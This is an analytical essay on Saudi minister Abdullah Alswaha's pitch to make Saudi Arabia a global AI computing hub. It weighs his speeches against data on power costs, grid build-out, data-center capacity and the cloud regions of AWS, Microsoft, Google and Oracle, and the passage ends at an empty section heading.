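# Abdullah Alswaha's case for Saudi Arabia as a global AI computing hub

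## Who Alswaha is and what he argues

Abdullah Alswaha is Saudi Arabia's minister of communications and information technology. His ministry (MCIT) supervises the country's telecoms and technology sector, sets its digital strategy and co-organises LEAP, the Riyadh technology conference where many foreign companies announce their Saudi investments. Its work falls under Vision 2030, the programme that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in 2016 to make the economy less dependent on oil. MCIT's *Annual Report* (2026) describes Saudi Arabia as already a regional technology hub and sets the goal of making it a global one, among the world's top 20 digital economies by 2030. Alswaha tells foreign governments and companies that the country can reach this goal through AI. He argues that AI needs energy, land and capital, and that the Kingdom has plenty of each, which makes it a natural place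 to run AI for the rest of the world.

Alswaha proposes to sell compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes from specialised chips in data centers. Training builds a model and can happen almost anywhere with enough electricity. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and some of it has to happen near users because distance adds delay.

The industry measures a data center's capacity by the electrical load it can serve, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW), though sources differ on whether they include cooling. Saudi data centers had a combined capacity of about 440 MW at the end of 2025. A would-be hub's most important customers are the hyperscalers, companies such as AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle that run very large cloud data centers worldwide. A hyperscaler serves each area from a cloud region, a group of data centers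 in that area.

### From productivity to exported computing

In April 2024 Alswaha joined a panel on AI and work at a World Economic Forum meeting in Riyadh. The business news site Sharikat Mubasher reported that he described a shift from the industrial revolution to an "intelligence revolution". He said labour accounted for $32 trillion of $100 trillion in economic output, and AI was augmenting or speeding up $1 trillion of that. (The site attributes the $100 trillion to Saudi Arabia, but that is roughly the size of the world economy.) Alswaha was not yet publicly making the case for Saudi Arabia as a global AI computing hub, and the site reported nothing about selling computing abroad.

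At LEAP in February 2025, Alswaha spoke about the digital economy, and his remarks in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia announces $14.9bn investment deals in LEAP 2025* (2025) are mostly about jobs and startups. He said Saudi Arabia's technology workforce had grown from 150,000 to 381,000, and that the country had seven startups worth over a billion dollars and half of the region's $260 billion digital economy. He also raised a theme he would return to, warning that only one or two billion people would join the "intelligence age" and 6.5 billion would miss it by 2030, which he called "as devastating as depriving an individual from getting access to oxygen, water and food".

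Alswaha's emphasis differed between two appearances in May 2025. In Riyadh he shared a stage with Elon Musk and, according to MCIT's *Elon Musk in Riyadh* (2025), spoke of Saudi-US relations moving from an energy-based economy to one of innovation and AI, with the Kingdom as a major hub. MCIT's news items mostly paraphrase the minister, so "hub" may be the press office's word. In Geneva he addressed the 160th anniversary of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Arab News' *Saudi communications minister urges decisive action, global cooperation to address AI divide* reports that he spoke there of an "existential gap" in access to AI. He said that a handful of regions held most of the computing power, many countries had no AI infrastructure, and the Global South had little part in writing the rules. He called for partnerships under the ITU to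 close the gap.

In November, Alswaha made an explicit commercial offer while moderating a session with Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington. He said that Saudi Arabia was committing capital, energy and land to the American AI industry, and would build sites for both training and inference. The text in Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang discuss* (2025) has passed through Chinese, so it doesn't preserve his exact words, but the meaning is clear. Musk used the session to announce a 500 MW data center with HUMAIN, the state-owned AI company, which would be larger than all the Kingdom's data centers at the time combined.

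At Davos in January 2026, Alswaha described an "energy wall" of 83 GW that the world needs, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Converging Technologies to Win* (2026). He offered more than 10 GW of Saudi capacity to help meet that need, and a price of 11 cents per million tokens (the units of text that AI models process). When the moderator asked whether the Kingdom wanted a place among the world's leading technology ecosystems, he answered that its ambitions were global. A month later, on the Microsoft AI Tour in Riyadh, he summed up his case by saying that leadership in AI requires computing, capital and customers.

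He made the same three points in Hong Kong in July 2026, at the first LEAP held in East Asia, and added geography. According to the Saudi daily Okaz (2026), he said that the Kingdom would link East and West and that large companies from the East had already begun building there. At LEAP in Riyadh on 31 August, he emphasized delivery. MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Leads AI Era* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that Saudi Arabia had set a global model for turning commitments into achievements. Ten days later he was in Silicon Valley looking for users. MCIT's *Communications Minister Discusses Strengthening Saudi Arabia’s AI Partnerships in Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that he talked with the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia about connecting the companies they fund to HUMAIN's computing. Riyadh Daily's *Communications Minister Strengthens Saudi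 Arabia’s AI Partnerships, Expands Computing Infrastructure* also reports a similar meeting with Sam Altman of OpenAI. The trip ended with what Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) described as an integrated model to attract AI companies and help them expand globally, backed by a plan for more than 14 GW.

Parts of Alswaha's argument hardly changed in two and a half years. He tells history as a series of ages, each with its own infrastructure, and he nearly always mentions the Kingdom's weight in its region. But what he offered did change. In 2024 he presented AI as something that would make workers more productive. In early 2025 he was offering a market and a workforce, and from that November he was offering electricity, turned into computing, for companies elsewhere to use. The timing probably owes something to HUMAIN,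 which gave him computing to sell after the state launched it in May 2025. The change is easy to miss because he kept using the older material. In Geneva and again in Hong Kong, for example, he cited women's 35 percent share of the technology workforce.

### Three gaps and three requirements

Alswaha describes three gaps in what the world has (computing, algorithms and data) and three requirements for a country to lead (computing, capital and customers). He used both lists on the Microsoft tour, and MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026) proposes a Saudi remedy for each gap. The remedy for computing is reliable energy for data centers, and the remedy for algorithms is Arabic language models, which could serve more than 400 million speakers. For data, it is closer integration between training and deployment, so that systems stay accurate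 in vital sectors. This last remedy is hard to match to its gap, because a data gap would ordinarily mean that some countries or languages have too little data to train on, and linking training to deployment does little about that.

The requirements are the version of his case aimed at investors, and they remain in use although his recent speeches have not always included them all. The ministry (MCIT) organized its pitch to data center developers, *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), under the same three words. "Customers" here means both the companies that rent computing in Saudi Arabia and the buyers those companies hope to reach from there, since the ministry speaks of helping clients scale from the Kingdom to global markets.

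Neither list includes chips, although computing depends on chips as much as on power. Alswaha himself said in Hong Kong that 90 percent of advanced chip manufacturing takes place in the East.

### The oil analogy and the argument behind it

At Davos he made his central comparison, saying that the Kingdom had energized the industrial age and "It's only natural that we energize the intelligent age." He said Saudi energy had helped the world create more than $100 trillion of economic value, and he wanted to help it reach "the next $100 trillion". According to the paraphrase in MCIT's *Saudi Arabia a Trusted Global Partner in Building the AI Ecosystem* (2026), he told a second Davos session that the energy gap of the last century had become a computing gap in this one, and that the largest energy provider therefore had a pivotal role in widening access to AI.

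The comparison with oil can be historical (Saudi Arabia supplied the last essential input, so it can supply the next) or literal. *‘Yes, it is an ambitious, crazy thing’* (Boak, 2025) takes it literally, describing the trillion-dollar Saudi investment pledge in Washington as largely about using oil and gas reserves to become an AI data hub. Huang's description in Washington of refineries turning into AI factories is close to this literal version.

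The literal version of the analogy is stronger, because electricity is an input to computing. The analogy is weak as history. Oil can be extracted only where there are deposits, so buyers had to deal with the countries that owned them. A data center can stand wherever there is power, a network connection and permission to import chips, so Saudi Arabia has competitors in computing that it never had in oil. The Kingdom's record as an oil exporter is evidence that it can run large energy projects, but not much evidence that anyone will need to buy computing from it.

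Alswaha has never set the argument out as a proof, but the speeches of 2025 and 2026 add up to this:

1. The world lacks the power that AI will need.
2. Saudi Arabia can supply power and land for data centers cheaply and fast.
3. It has the capital to build them.
4. Customers will come.
5. Therefore Saudi Arabia becomes a global hub for AI computing.

Premise 1 has independent support. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, finds that grid capacity, permits and political opposition are increasingly constraining American projects. But it also finds that US projects still move faster than those in most other countries, and that the Gulf states as a group are offering developers energy and capital. So premises 2 and 3 support Alswaha's case only if Saudi Arabia is cheaper and faster than rivals such as Texas or Abu Dhabi. The first three premises cannot guarantee premise 4, because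 power, land and money will get data centers built, but those centers can still stand half empty. Alswaha conceded something similar at Davos, where he warned that attention to supply alone would bring "winters and bubbles".

### Three meanings of "hub"

How much the argument has to prove depends on what a hub is, and the speeches slide between at least three meanings.

Alswaha's more modest claim is for Saudi Arabia as the largest computing center in the region. The figures on the regional digital economy from LEAP 2025 support this, as does much of the Microsoft tour speech. The best evidence is his statement in Hong Kong that Saudi Arabia has 47 percent of the data center capacity operating in the Middle East and North Africa. If that figure is right, the regional claim is more or less true today.

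A hub can also be an exporter, a country that runs AI for customers elsewhere. Alswaha uses the word this way in Washington, at Davos, in Silicon Valley and in Hong Kong, where he spoke of linking East and West. *Saudi Arabia Can Become Global AI Hub Connecting East and West* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) describes that link as a bridge between Asian technology and global markets. The purest example of the export model is DataVolt, a private Riyadh developer working with HUMAIN. It told Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, that it would sell abroad all 1.5 GW planned at NEOM, the new development in the north-west. DataVolt has broken ground on the first 100 MW.

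In the most ambitious sense, a global hub would be a third AI power after the United States and China. Martin gives this as the Saudi aim, and Al Majalla's *US-Saudi Investment Forum takes economic ties to greater heights* (2025) calls it Riyadh's intention. Alswaha never quite says it in his reported speeches. He came closest at LEAP 2026, where, according to the ministry, he described a country advancing toward leading the AI era. Saudi Arabia might also be a distant third, since the United States held almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, by the Carnegie Endowment's count, which left about a quarter for China and everyone else.

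Neither the April 2024 panel nor the ITU speech supports any of these claims about computing, and it is unclear what "hub" refers to in the Riyadh session with Musk.

### What the computing is for

The sharpest recorded challenge to Alswaha came from two of his fellow panelists at Davos. Vimal Kapur, who runs the industrial company Honeywell, said that when anyone tells him the world needs more power for AI, he asks, "but what are you gonna do with that?" He thought power was worth building for healthcare or economic growth, but probably not for better pictures and videos. Laura D'Andrea Tyson, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, said the hyperscalers were racing one another to artificial general intelligence, AI that could do almost any mental work as well as people, and "They're not even sure why." She also doubted that they could sell enough to justify the money they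 had raised.

Alswaha agreed with both of them and said their point supported the Saudi approach, which he described as "about acceleration and adoption coming together". That meant building the supply and putting AI to use at the same time. When Tyson asked where the demand was coming from, he replied, "To save lives." He cited radiologists in a Saudi virtual hospital who read more scans with the help of AI agents, and a billion dollars of efficiency gains in a year at Aramco, the state oil company.

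Adoption at home is a reasonable answer to Kapur's question for the computing Saudi Arabia uses itself, but not for the computing it exports. If xAI or a startup from Sequoia's portfolio rents the computing, the tenant decides whether to use it to read scans or make funny videos, and the Kingdom has no say. Gigawatts of computing are also far more than a country's hospitals are likely to need.

The claim about poorer countries has the same difficulty. Alswaha's compute gap covers both a global shortage of computing power and its uneven distribution. In Geneva he was talking about distribution, but by February 2026 his remedy was energy for data centers, which addresses the shortage. Saudi data centers would ease the shortage wherever their customers live, and might lower prices a little for everyone. They would also put some of the world's computing outside the United States and China, which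 has some value because computing is so concentrated there.

Under Alswaha's plan, a country with no AI infrastructure would still have none, and would rent computing power from Saudi Arabia instead of the United States. The users he has courted by name are American companies and investors. He has not, in any of the speeches, offered poorer countries reserved capacity, a lower price or a say in how the computing is run. The Arabic models are the most promising exception, since many Arabic speakers live in poor countries and a good model in their language is useful to them wherever it runs. Otherwise, the plan as he has described it adds one more owner of concentrated computing power. His oil analogy fits this outcome, perhaps better than he intends, because poor countries also bought Saudi oil at the world price.

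## Energy and land: does cheap power make computing cheap?

Alswaha gives more figures for power than for any other part of his argument, but only one of them, 467 MW, refers to data centers that exist. At Davos in January 2026, he said the world needed 83 GW and the Kingdom was offering more than 10 GW. In Hong Kong in July, Okaz reported, he cited 467 MW of operating data centers, 3 GW by 2030, 6.9 GW by 2034 and 12.8 GW of power available now.

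### What the gigawatts measure

The 12.8 GW is electricity, and the data centers that would use it have not yet been built. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes it as available generation capacity, which would mean idle power stations. The ministry's August 2026 catalogue calls it "available power capacity distributed across the grid", which sounds more like the total the grid could deliver at various connection points.

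The second reading fits the other evidence better. Al-Kinani (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* that data centers may require another 2.5 to 5 GW of generation by 2030, which would be odd if 12.8 GW of generating capacity were sitting unused. Drawing 12.8 GW around the clock would also use 112 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, a third of all the electricity Saudi Arabia used in 2024. The ministry doesn't say in the catalogue whether the grid could supply 12.8 GW on an August afternoon.

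Alswaha gave no date or source for the 83 GW, but the figure is plausible. *AI and Energy* (Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Saudi energy think tank KAPSARC, puts the capacity of the world's data centers at about 112 GW in 2024. Using projections from S&P Global, it forecasts that this capacity will double by 2030.

### What the ministry offers developers

MCIT offers developers more than 80 square kilometers of land in the catalogue, divided into 50 sites, and gives priority to five clusters. It promises to allocate a site within two months of a request and to issue a building permit two months after receiving a masterplan. Land is seldom scarce, but Alshehri and colleagues point out that sites with a substation, fiber and cooling within reach are hard to find. The offer is therefore useful mainly because the ministry has chosen sites near utilities.

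The ministry promises a temporary power supply within 6 months, so that construction can start, and an electricity tariff fixed for 15 years. It puts the full time to market, including the permanent grid connection, at under 30 months ("less than 27-30 months" in a footnote). Elsewhere in the same document, it promises 10 to 24 months. Perhaps the shorter figure covers smaller projects, or centers that open before their full connection is ready, but the ministry doesn't explain the difference. For a developer who needs hundreds of megawatts, the longer estimate is the safer one to plan on, and it would give a project starting in August 2026 full power around the start of 2029.

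### Three prices for a kilowatt-hour

Claims about cheap Saudi electricity often rest on the cost of generating solar power, which is lower than the price any data center will pay. The Al-Shuaiba solar project drew attention for a generation cost of $0.0104 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), among the lowest in the world. That figure covers power at the solar farm while the sun shines, but excludes the cost of the grid and of the data center's supply at night.

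The published Saudi electricity tariff for cloud computing is 18 halalas (about $0.048), more than four times as much. Industrial users pay about $0.053. Both rates are still low by international standards.

AI data centers may pay a different rate. When Alshehri and colleagues wrote in December 2025, the authorities had not yet set a tariff for them, so the study used the cloud rate as a stand-in. Eight months later, the ministry advertised "globally competitive tariffs" in its catalogue but gave no figure. A tariff fixed for 15 years would be valuable to a developer at almost any reasonable price, but someone on the Saudi side would bear the risk of rising fuel and grid costs.

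### How much of the cost is electricity?

Alshehri and colleagues built a model to find the lowest price at which a Saudi data center could sell computing and break even. They add up everything the center costs over 15 years, discount the later years at 10 percent, and divide by the computing it delivers, discounted in the same way. Their formula is easier to follow as one average year for one kilowatt of computers:

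| Item | How it arises | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10,000, spread over 15 years at 10 percent | about $1,195 |
| Operation and maintenance | 10 percent of capital | $1,000 |
| Electricity | 8,760 hours × 80 percent use × PUE of 1.5 × $0.048 | about $505 |
| Total | | about $2,700 |

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so at a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other overheads use half as much electricity as the computers. The 80 percent is the load factor, or average use as a share of peak use. With chips of middling efficiency, the kilowatt supports about 5,300 exaFLOP over the year (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). Dividing $2,700 by 5,300 gives the study's baseline of $0.51 per exaFLOP.

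Idle machines raise this cost far more than expensive power does. At a load factor of about 10 percent, the cost passes $3.40 because the owner has to recover nearly the same outlay from an eighth of the output. According to the study, doubling the electricity price adds "at least" 10 percent to the cost. That seems to be a cautious reading of a chart, since the formula gives about 19 percent at the baseline.

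Even so, 19 percent is probably too high, because the $10,000 of capital almost certainly leaves out the chips. The study defines it as the cost of construction and lists no servers. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives $8 to $12 million per megawatt for building an American data center, or about $10,000 per kilowatt, and counts the hardware separately. The Saudi ministry's catalogue also suggests that the chips are extra, since it lists 3 GW by 2030 alongside $130 billion of capital spending, or about $43,000 per kilowatt.

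Leaving out the cost of chips makes electricity look more important than it is. It also makes upgrading to better chips look free, because the model includes the extra computing they provide but not their extra cost.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, does include the chips. It estimates that a typical American data center with 1 GW of Nvidia GB200 systems costs $8.5 billion a year. The total would be $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven, which implies that the equipment costs roughly $30 billion, or $30,000 per kilowatt. Adding that cost alone to the KAPSARC model cuts the effect of doubling the power price from 19 percent to about 8 percent.

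Epoch AI's inputs can also be used to estimate directly what a Saudi tariff would save. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kWh, a PUE of 1.14 and average use of 71 percent, which gives an electricity bill of about $0.59 billion, or 7 percent of the total.

| Case | Electricity used per year | Price per kWh | Annual bill | Saving as a share of $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American center | 7.1 TWh | 8.34 cents | $591 million | |
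| Saudi tariff, same PUE | 7.1 TWh | 4.8 cents | $340 million | 3.0 percent |
| Saudi tariff, PUE of 1.5 | 9.3 TWh | 4.8 cents | $448 million | 1.7 percent |

The last row accounts for Saudi Arabia's heat. It uses a PUE of 1.5, about the current national average, at which the same computing takes almost a third more electricity than in Epoch AI's American center. New Saudi centers should do better (the NEOM campus is aiming for less than 1.3), so their saving would fall between the two rows.

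This example assumes that an AI center pays the cloud tariff and that chips, buildings, finance, staff and taxes cost the same in both countries. Those costs will differ, and even small differences would exceed the electricity saving. For example, the ministry has offered to waive customs duty on AI chips. Each percentage point of duty on $30 billion of equipment adds $300 million, more than the cheaper power saves in a year. American electricity prices also vary a lot from state to state, so the saving over the cheapest American sites would be smaller.

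Free electricity would cut the total cost by only 7 percent. The KAPSARC study nevertheless repeats a claim that Saudi operators can achieve total costs up to 30 percent lower than in comparable markets, citing a keynote by HUMAIN's chief executive. If any project does save 30 percent, most of the saving must come from something other than cheaper electricity.

Alswaha's figure of 11 cents per million tokens is also weak evidence of cheap power, because even a very low figure would mostly reflect the chip and the model. According to the transcript in Digital Watch, he said that the Kingdom had "clocked" the figure in 2025, and he linked it to Jonathan Ross, founder of the chip company Groq, and to Aramco, which placed an early order with him. The chips were therefore probably Groq's, which are designed for inference and run in a center in Dammam. Alswaha didn't say whether 11 cents was a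 cost or a selling price. He also didn't name the model, and a small model can cost a small fraction of what a large one does per token.

### Is Saudi power faster?

A better case for Saudi power depends on how soon a customer can get it. A company that can't get a grid connection at home will hardly care about a 3 percent saving. Based on Epoch AI's numbers, a 1 GW center that sells its computing at 10 percent above cost would make about $425 million of profit in six months. If opening six months earlier adds six months of such sales, it is worth as much as 20 months of the Saudi electricity discount.

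Asked in October 2026 whether Saudi Arabia could supply electricity to data centers faster than the United States, Siemens Energy chief executive Christian Bruch answered "yes, I think so", according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *رئيس "سيمنز للطاقة": السعودية قادرة على توفير الكهرباء للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). He praised the Kingdom for setting clear targets to 2030 and turning them into specific orders for power plants, and said that six months either way could make a large difference to an AI project.

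Bruch knows the equipment market well, but he also sells to the Saudis. In November his company announced a seven-year, €1.4 billion agreement to supply the Kingdom with transformers and other high-voltage equipment, according to trend.at's *Siemens Energy erzielt Milliarden-Deal in Saudi-Arabien* (2026).

The published waiting times support him only in part. Alshehri and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency for American connection queues of one to three years on average, and more than seven in parts of Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centers. The Saudi ministry's 27 to 30 months falls within the average American range, but it covers the whole route to market rather than only the queue. Saudi Arabia would clearly be faster than Northern Virginia, but may or may not be faster than a good site elsewhere in the United States. The ministry's figure is also a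 promise that has not yet been tested on a center of several hundred megawatts.

Keeping the promise will take a lot of construction. The Kingdom is upgrading half of its grid (Joudah, 2026, *Saudi Arabia upgrading 50% of power grid as demand climbs*). It plans to extend its transmission lines from about 96,500 km in 2024 to 160,000 km by 2030, and to increase its substations from 1,235 to 1,650. Other countries are competing for the same equipment, and buyers of high-voltage transformers wait more than two years. Siemens Energy is expanding its Dammam factory to make large transformers, which should help.

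Gas turbines may be the tighter limit. Salman (2026), in *Siemens Energy*, reports that the Middle East's expansion of power generation is straining the supply. Bruch said his company's turbine sales already stretch to 2032, though he thought it could still find some for Saudi Arabia before 2030, depending on the size and the parts. Siemens Energy had already won contracts in 2024 and 2025 to equip four Saudi gas plants with a total capacity of about 7.6 GW, and two were due to start supplying the grid in 2027. Homes and factories will also use that electricity, but it makes the 2030 target more plausible than the 2034 one, which may depend on turbines that nobody has yet ordered.

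### Summer, water and gas

Saudi demand for electricity peaks in summer, when air conditioners run hardest and data centers also need the most cooling. AI centers run day and night, while solar power covers the afternoon well but produces nothing after dark. The batteries that the Kingdom plans to install, 48,000 megawatt-hours in total, could supply 12.8 GW for less than four hours. For now, a round-the-clock supply of 12.8 GW would come mostly from gas.

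Water looks like less of a problem than the desert setting suggests. Alshehri and colleagues quote water use of 25 to 30 million liters a year per megawatt of data center capacity. At that rate, 3 GW of data centers would need 200,000 to 250,000 cubic meters a day, about 3 or 4 percent of the treated water capacity listed in the ministry's catalogue. A single large campus could still strain a local supply. Developers can choose cooling systems that use almost no water, but these tend to need more electricity in a hot climate.

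Emissions are harder to reduce through engineering. At Davos, Honeywell's Kapur said that gas was the only source that could grow fast enough to supply data centers, because nuclear plants take more than ten years to build. Saudi Arabia also still burns a lot of oil for electricity. Assuming the 2022 mix of 41 percent oil and 58 percent gas, Alshehri and colleagues estimate that the country's data centers would emit 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030 if every announced project were finished, up from 1.6 million in 2024. The 2030 figure would equal about 4 percent of the country's present emissions.

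According to the study, a grid running half on renewables and half on gas, with more efficient cooling, would cut emissions from 24 million tonnes to 7.7 million. This is optimistic, because renewables made up less than 1 percent of the mix in 2022 and the official goal is to reach half by 2030. The study also treats half of generating capacity as half of the electricity, although solar panels generate nothing at night. Emissions matter commercially too, since most of the hyperscalers Alswaha hopes to attract have pledged to reach net zero and would have to account for power from Saudi gas.

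### From 467 MW to 3 GW

Saudi Arabia has built quickly so far. In 2021 it had only 68 MW of data centers, and by early 2026 it had passed 467 MW, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026). To reach 3 GW by the end of 2030 it would have to add more than 500 MW a year, which is more than everything it has now, every year. The KAPSARC study's three scenarios for 2030 show where the official targets lie:

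| Capacity | MW | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Operating, early 2026 | 467 | The ministry's count |
| KAPSARC baseline, 2030 | 1,050 | General-purpose centers, with no major AI expansion |
| KAPSARC moderate growth, 2030 | 2,000 | The baseline plus AI projects in permitting or early execution |
| Official target, 2030 | 3,000 | See below |
| KAPSARC high growth, 2030 | 4,100 | The baseline plus every announced AI project |
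| Official target, 2034 | 6,900 | Total data center capacity |

Alshehri and colleagues call the lowest scenario a "credible and conservative planning baseline" and warn that some announced projects may never be built. They give the national target for 2030 as 1.3 GW. By July 2026 Alswaha put the target at 3 GW, more than double the figure from well under a year earlier.

The new 3 GW target is more ambitious if it counts only AI data centers. In Hong Kong, Alswaha presented it as data center capacity in general, which would require about half of the less certain AI projects to be finished on time. In the catalogue, the ministry labels it AI data center capacity. The high-growth scenario includes 3,050 MW of AI capacity, so meeting the target under this definition would require practically every announced project to be finished by 2030.

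Even if Saudi Arabia succeeds, its share of the world total would be modest. Three gigawatts would be a little over 1 percent of the 224 GW that S&P Global projects worldwide for 2030. That total includes ordinary corporate server rooms, so this comparison understates the Saudi share of AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the major makers as of 2025 would draw about 30 GW. Three gigawatts would be a tenth of that, though the stock of chips will be much larger by 2030.

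Alswaha's regional claim also depends on definitions. If 467 MW is 47 percent of the capacity in the Middle East and North Africa, the whole region has about 1 GW. The S&P Global data in the KAPSARC study give the Middle East 5.3 GW in 2024, about five times as much. The two counts must cover different kinds of facility, and perhaps different countries. Saudi Arabia's 467 MW would be less than 10 percent of the larger total.

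## Customers: what AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle and Microsoft have committed

Alswaha's best evidence that customers will come to Saudi Arabia is that all four of the large cloud companies he courts have committed to cloud regions there. At the end of November 2026, Google Cloud and Oracle were serving customers from their Saudi regions, and AWS and Microsoft were weeks or days from opening theirs.

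### What each company has promised and opened

In March 2024, Amazon announced that it planned to invest more than $5.3 billion in the AWS region and open it in 2026. The plan includes training programmes, two innovation centers for startups, and three availability zones, separate sites with their own power and cooling, far enough apart that a fire or power cut at one shouldn't stop the others. At LEAP 2026 the company said the region was on track for December, according to MCIT's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). That was still the plan on 28 November, when the software firm Ifynx checked every provider's status for *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026).

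AWS's Middle East manager, Madhavi Reddy, put the company's capital investment in the Kingdom at more than $10.3 billion, including the $5.3 billion, in Al-Eqtisadiah's *أمازون ويب تستثمر 10.3 مليار دولار في السعودية* (2026). The difference is close to the $5 billion that AWS and HUMAIN announced in 2025 for their planned AI Zone.

Microsoft has taken longer to open its region, which it announced at LEAP in February 2023. Alswaha put the investment at $2.1 billion at the event. MENA Startup Digest's *Microsoft to Launch Saudi Arabia East Cloud Region in November 2026* dates the end of construction to 2024. Microsoft (2026) promised in February that customers could use the region from the fourth quarter, and at LEAP on 31 August Microsoft (2026) narrowed that to November. Ifynx found that the company's own list still marked the region "coming soon" on 28 November. Even if the region opened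 the next day, the finished buildings would have stood for about two years without outside customers. Microsoft doesn't explain the wait in either statement, but the wait is a reason not to count a completed building as working capacity.

Google Cloud opened its Dammam region in November 2023. Customers billed in Saudi Arabia have to buy through CNTXT, Google's exclusive reseller. In October 2024, Google and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, announced a separate AI hub near Dammam, which would hold Google's own AI chips as well as graphics processors. Google's AI infrastructure was again among the announcements at LEAP in February 2025. Later that year, Google and PIF put their investment in the hub at $10 billion.

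Oracle was the first of the four to open a cloud region in Saudi Arabia, in Jeddah in 2020. In February 2023 it promised $1.5 billion to expand and to add a region in Riyadh, which opened in 2024. It had also planned a region at NEOM, but only Jeddah and Riyadh are now running. In May 2025 it pledged $14 billion over ten years, which may include some of the money promised earlier.

| Project | Announced | Sum | Status at the end of November 2026 |
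|---|---|---|---|
| AWS region | March 2024 | over $5.3 billion | Due in December |
| Microsoft region, Dammam | February 2023 | $2.1 billion | Built, "coming soon" |
| Google Cloud region, Dammam | | | Running since 2023 |
| Google Cloud and PIF AI hub | October 2024 | $10 billion | Announced |
| Oracle regions, Jeddah and Riyadh | Riyadh in February 2023 | $1.5 billion | Both running |
| Oracle's wider expansion | May 2025 | $14 billion over ten years | Announced |

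With AWS's larger figure, these commitments total $36 billion to $38 billion, less than 30 percent of the $130 billion that the ministry's catalogue lists for its 2030 target. The real share is smaller, because Saudi partners will pay for part of the Google and AWS projects and Oracle's pledge runs to 2035.

The sums are also small for the companies. Amazon committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026 alone, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The whole $5.3 billion, spread over several years, is 2.4 percent of that.

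At LEAP 2024, Alswaha said Saudi Arabia was the only country in the region with "all hyperscalers". That was fair for the Gulf if announced plans count, since Google had no cloud region in the UAE at the time. But only Google and Oracle had cloud regions running in Saudi Arabia when he spoke, and AWS had just announced its plans. The claim was wrong for the wider Middle East, because Israel already had working cloud regions from all four companies.

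### What the LEAP totals count

The conference totals look like a better measure of momentum: $11.9 billion in 2024, $14.9 billion in 2025 and more than $15 billion in 2026. They are totals of announcements, though, and the announcements are for very different things. AWS's region made up 45 percent of the 2024 figure. The 2025 list included:

- $2 billion for a partnership between Lenovo and Alat, a PIF company, to make computers and servers in Riyadh
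- $1.5 billion for Groq's inference chips, with Aramco's digital arm
- $500 million from Salesforce and $300 million from Databricks, both software companies
- $150 million from Tencent Cloud for a cloud region
- $140 million from the AI chip company SambaNova

A server factory adds no computing power that a customer in Riyadh or Frankfurt can rent, though it may be good industrial policy. Software companies spend part of their money on offices, staff and training.

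The money for the two largest items on this list came from Saudi Arabia, so they aren't foreign investment in the ordinary sense. Alat paid Lenovo $2 billion for convertible bonds, and Groq described its $1.5 billion as a commitment from Saudi Arabia. The two items make up almost a quarter of the 2025 total.

Adding together the totals from different years would be even riskier. At LEAP 2026, AWS and Microsoft gave opening dates for regions they had announced at earlier conferences. If the 2026 total includes the investment in those regions, the ministry has counted it twice.

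### Who the regions are for

Even a large investment in a cloud region can be weak evidence for Alswaha's argument. Companies build many regions for customers who want their data nearby or whose governments require it to stay in the country (data residency). A region built for those customers would make sense in Saudi Arabia even if Saudi power were expensive.

The companies mostly give reasons of this kind. In 2024 Amazon cited customers who want to keep content in the country, shorter delays for users, and demand "in the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and across the Middle East". The mention of the Middle East suggests some regional exports, but the customers Amazon quoted were Saudi companies such as the dairy producer Almarai and the mobile operator Mobily. Two years later, Reddy said the cloud region would help government bodies and companies store and process data locally, in line with Saudi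 rules.

Microsoft's reasons are even more domestic. In February it described a region for "government and key industries in the Kingdom", and its examples were the Saudi utility developer Acwa and Qiddiya, a Saudi development project. In August it said the region would contribute to the Kingdom's ambition to become a global AI hub, but the economic case it published at the same time is about the Saudi economy. That case comes from a Microsoft-sponsored study by the research firm IDC. IDC expects Microsoft, its partners and its customers to generate $44 billion of new revenue between 2027 and 2030, and attributes 13.4 percent of it, about $5.9 billion, to the new region.

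Oracle markets its two Saudi regions for data residency and disaster recovery inside the country, according to Ifynx. A customer can back up its Riyadh systems in Jeddah without sending data abroad.

None of the AWS and Microsoft announcements gives Saudi electricity as a reason for building. That isn't conclusive, since press releases are written for customers, who rarely care where the power comes from. The number of regions elsewhere is stronger evidence against the hub claim, because there would be dozens of global computing hubs if having a region were enough to make a country one. AWS's Saudi region will be its 40th, and Microsoft has more than 70 regions in 33 countries. Microsoft has opened one in Qatar and says it intends to build another in Kuwait.

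Alswaha, by contrast, said of the AWS launch that Saudi Arabia was strengthening its position as a global computing partner. The planned AI Zone fits that description better than the AWS region does, because AWS and HUMAIN intend it for training and inference, but it is planned to provide at most 50 MW by 2028. The Google hub might fit too, depending on who rents it. For the ordinary cloud regions, he is describing what he hopes they could lead to.

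### The case for exporting computing

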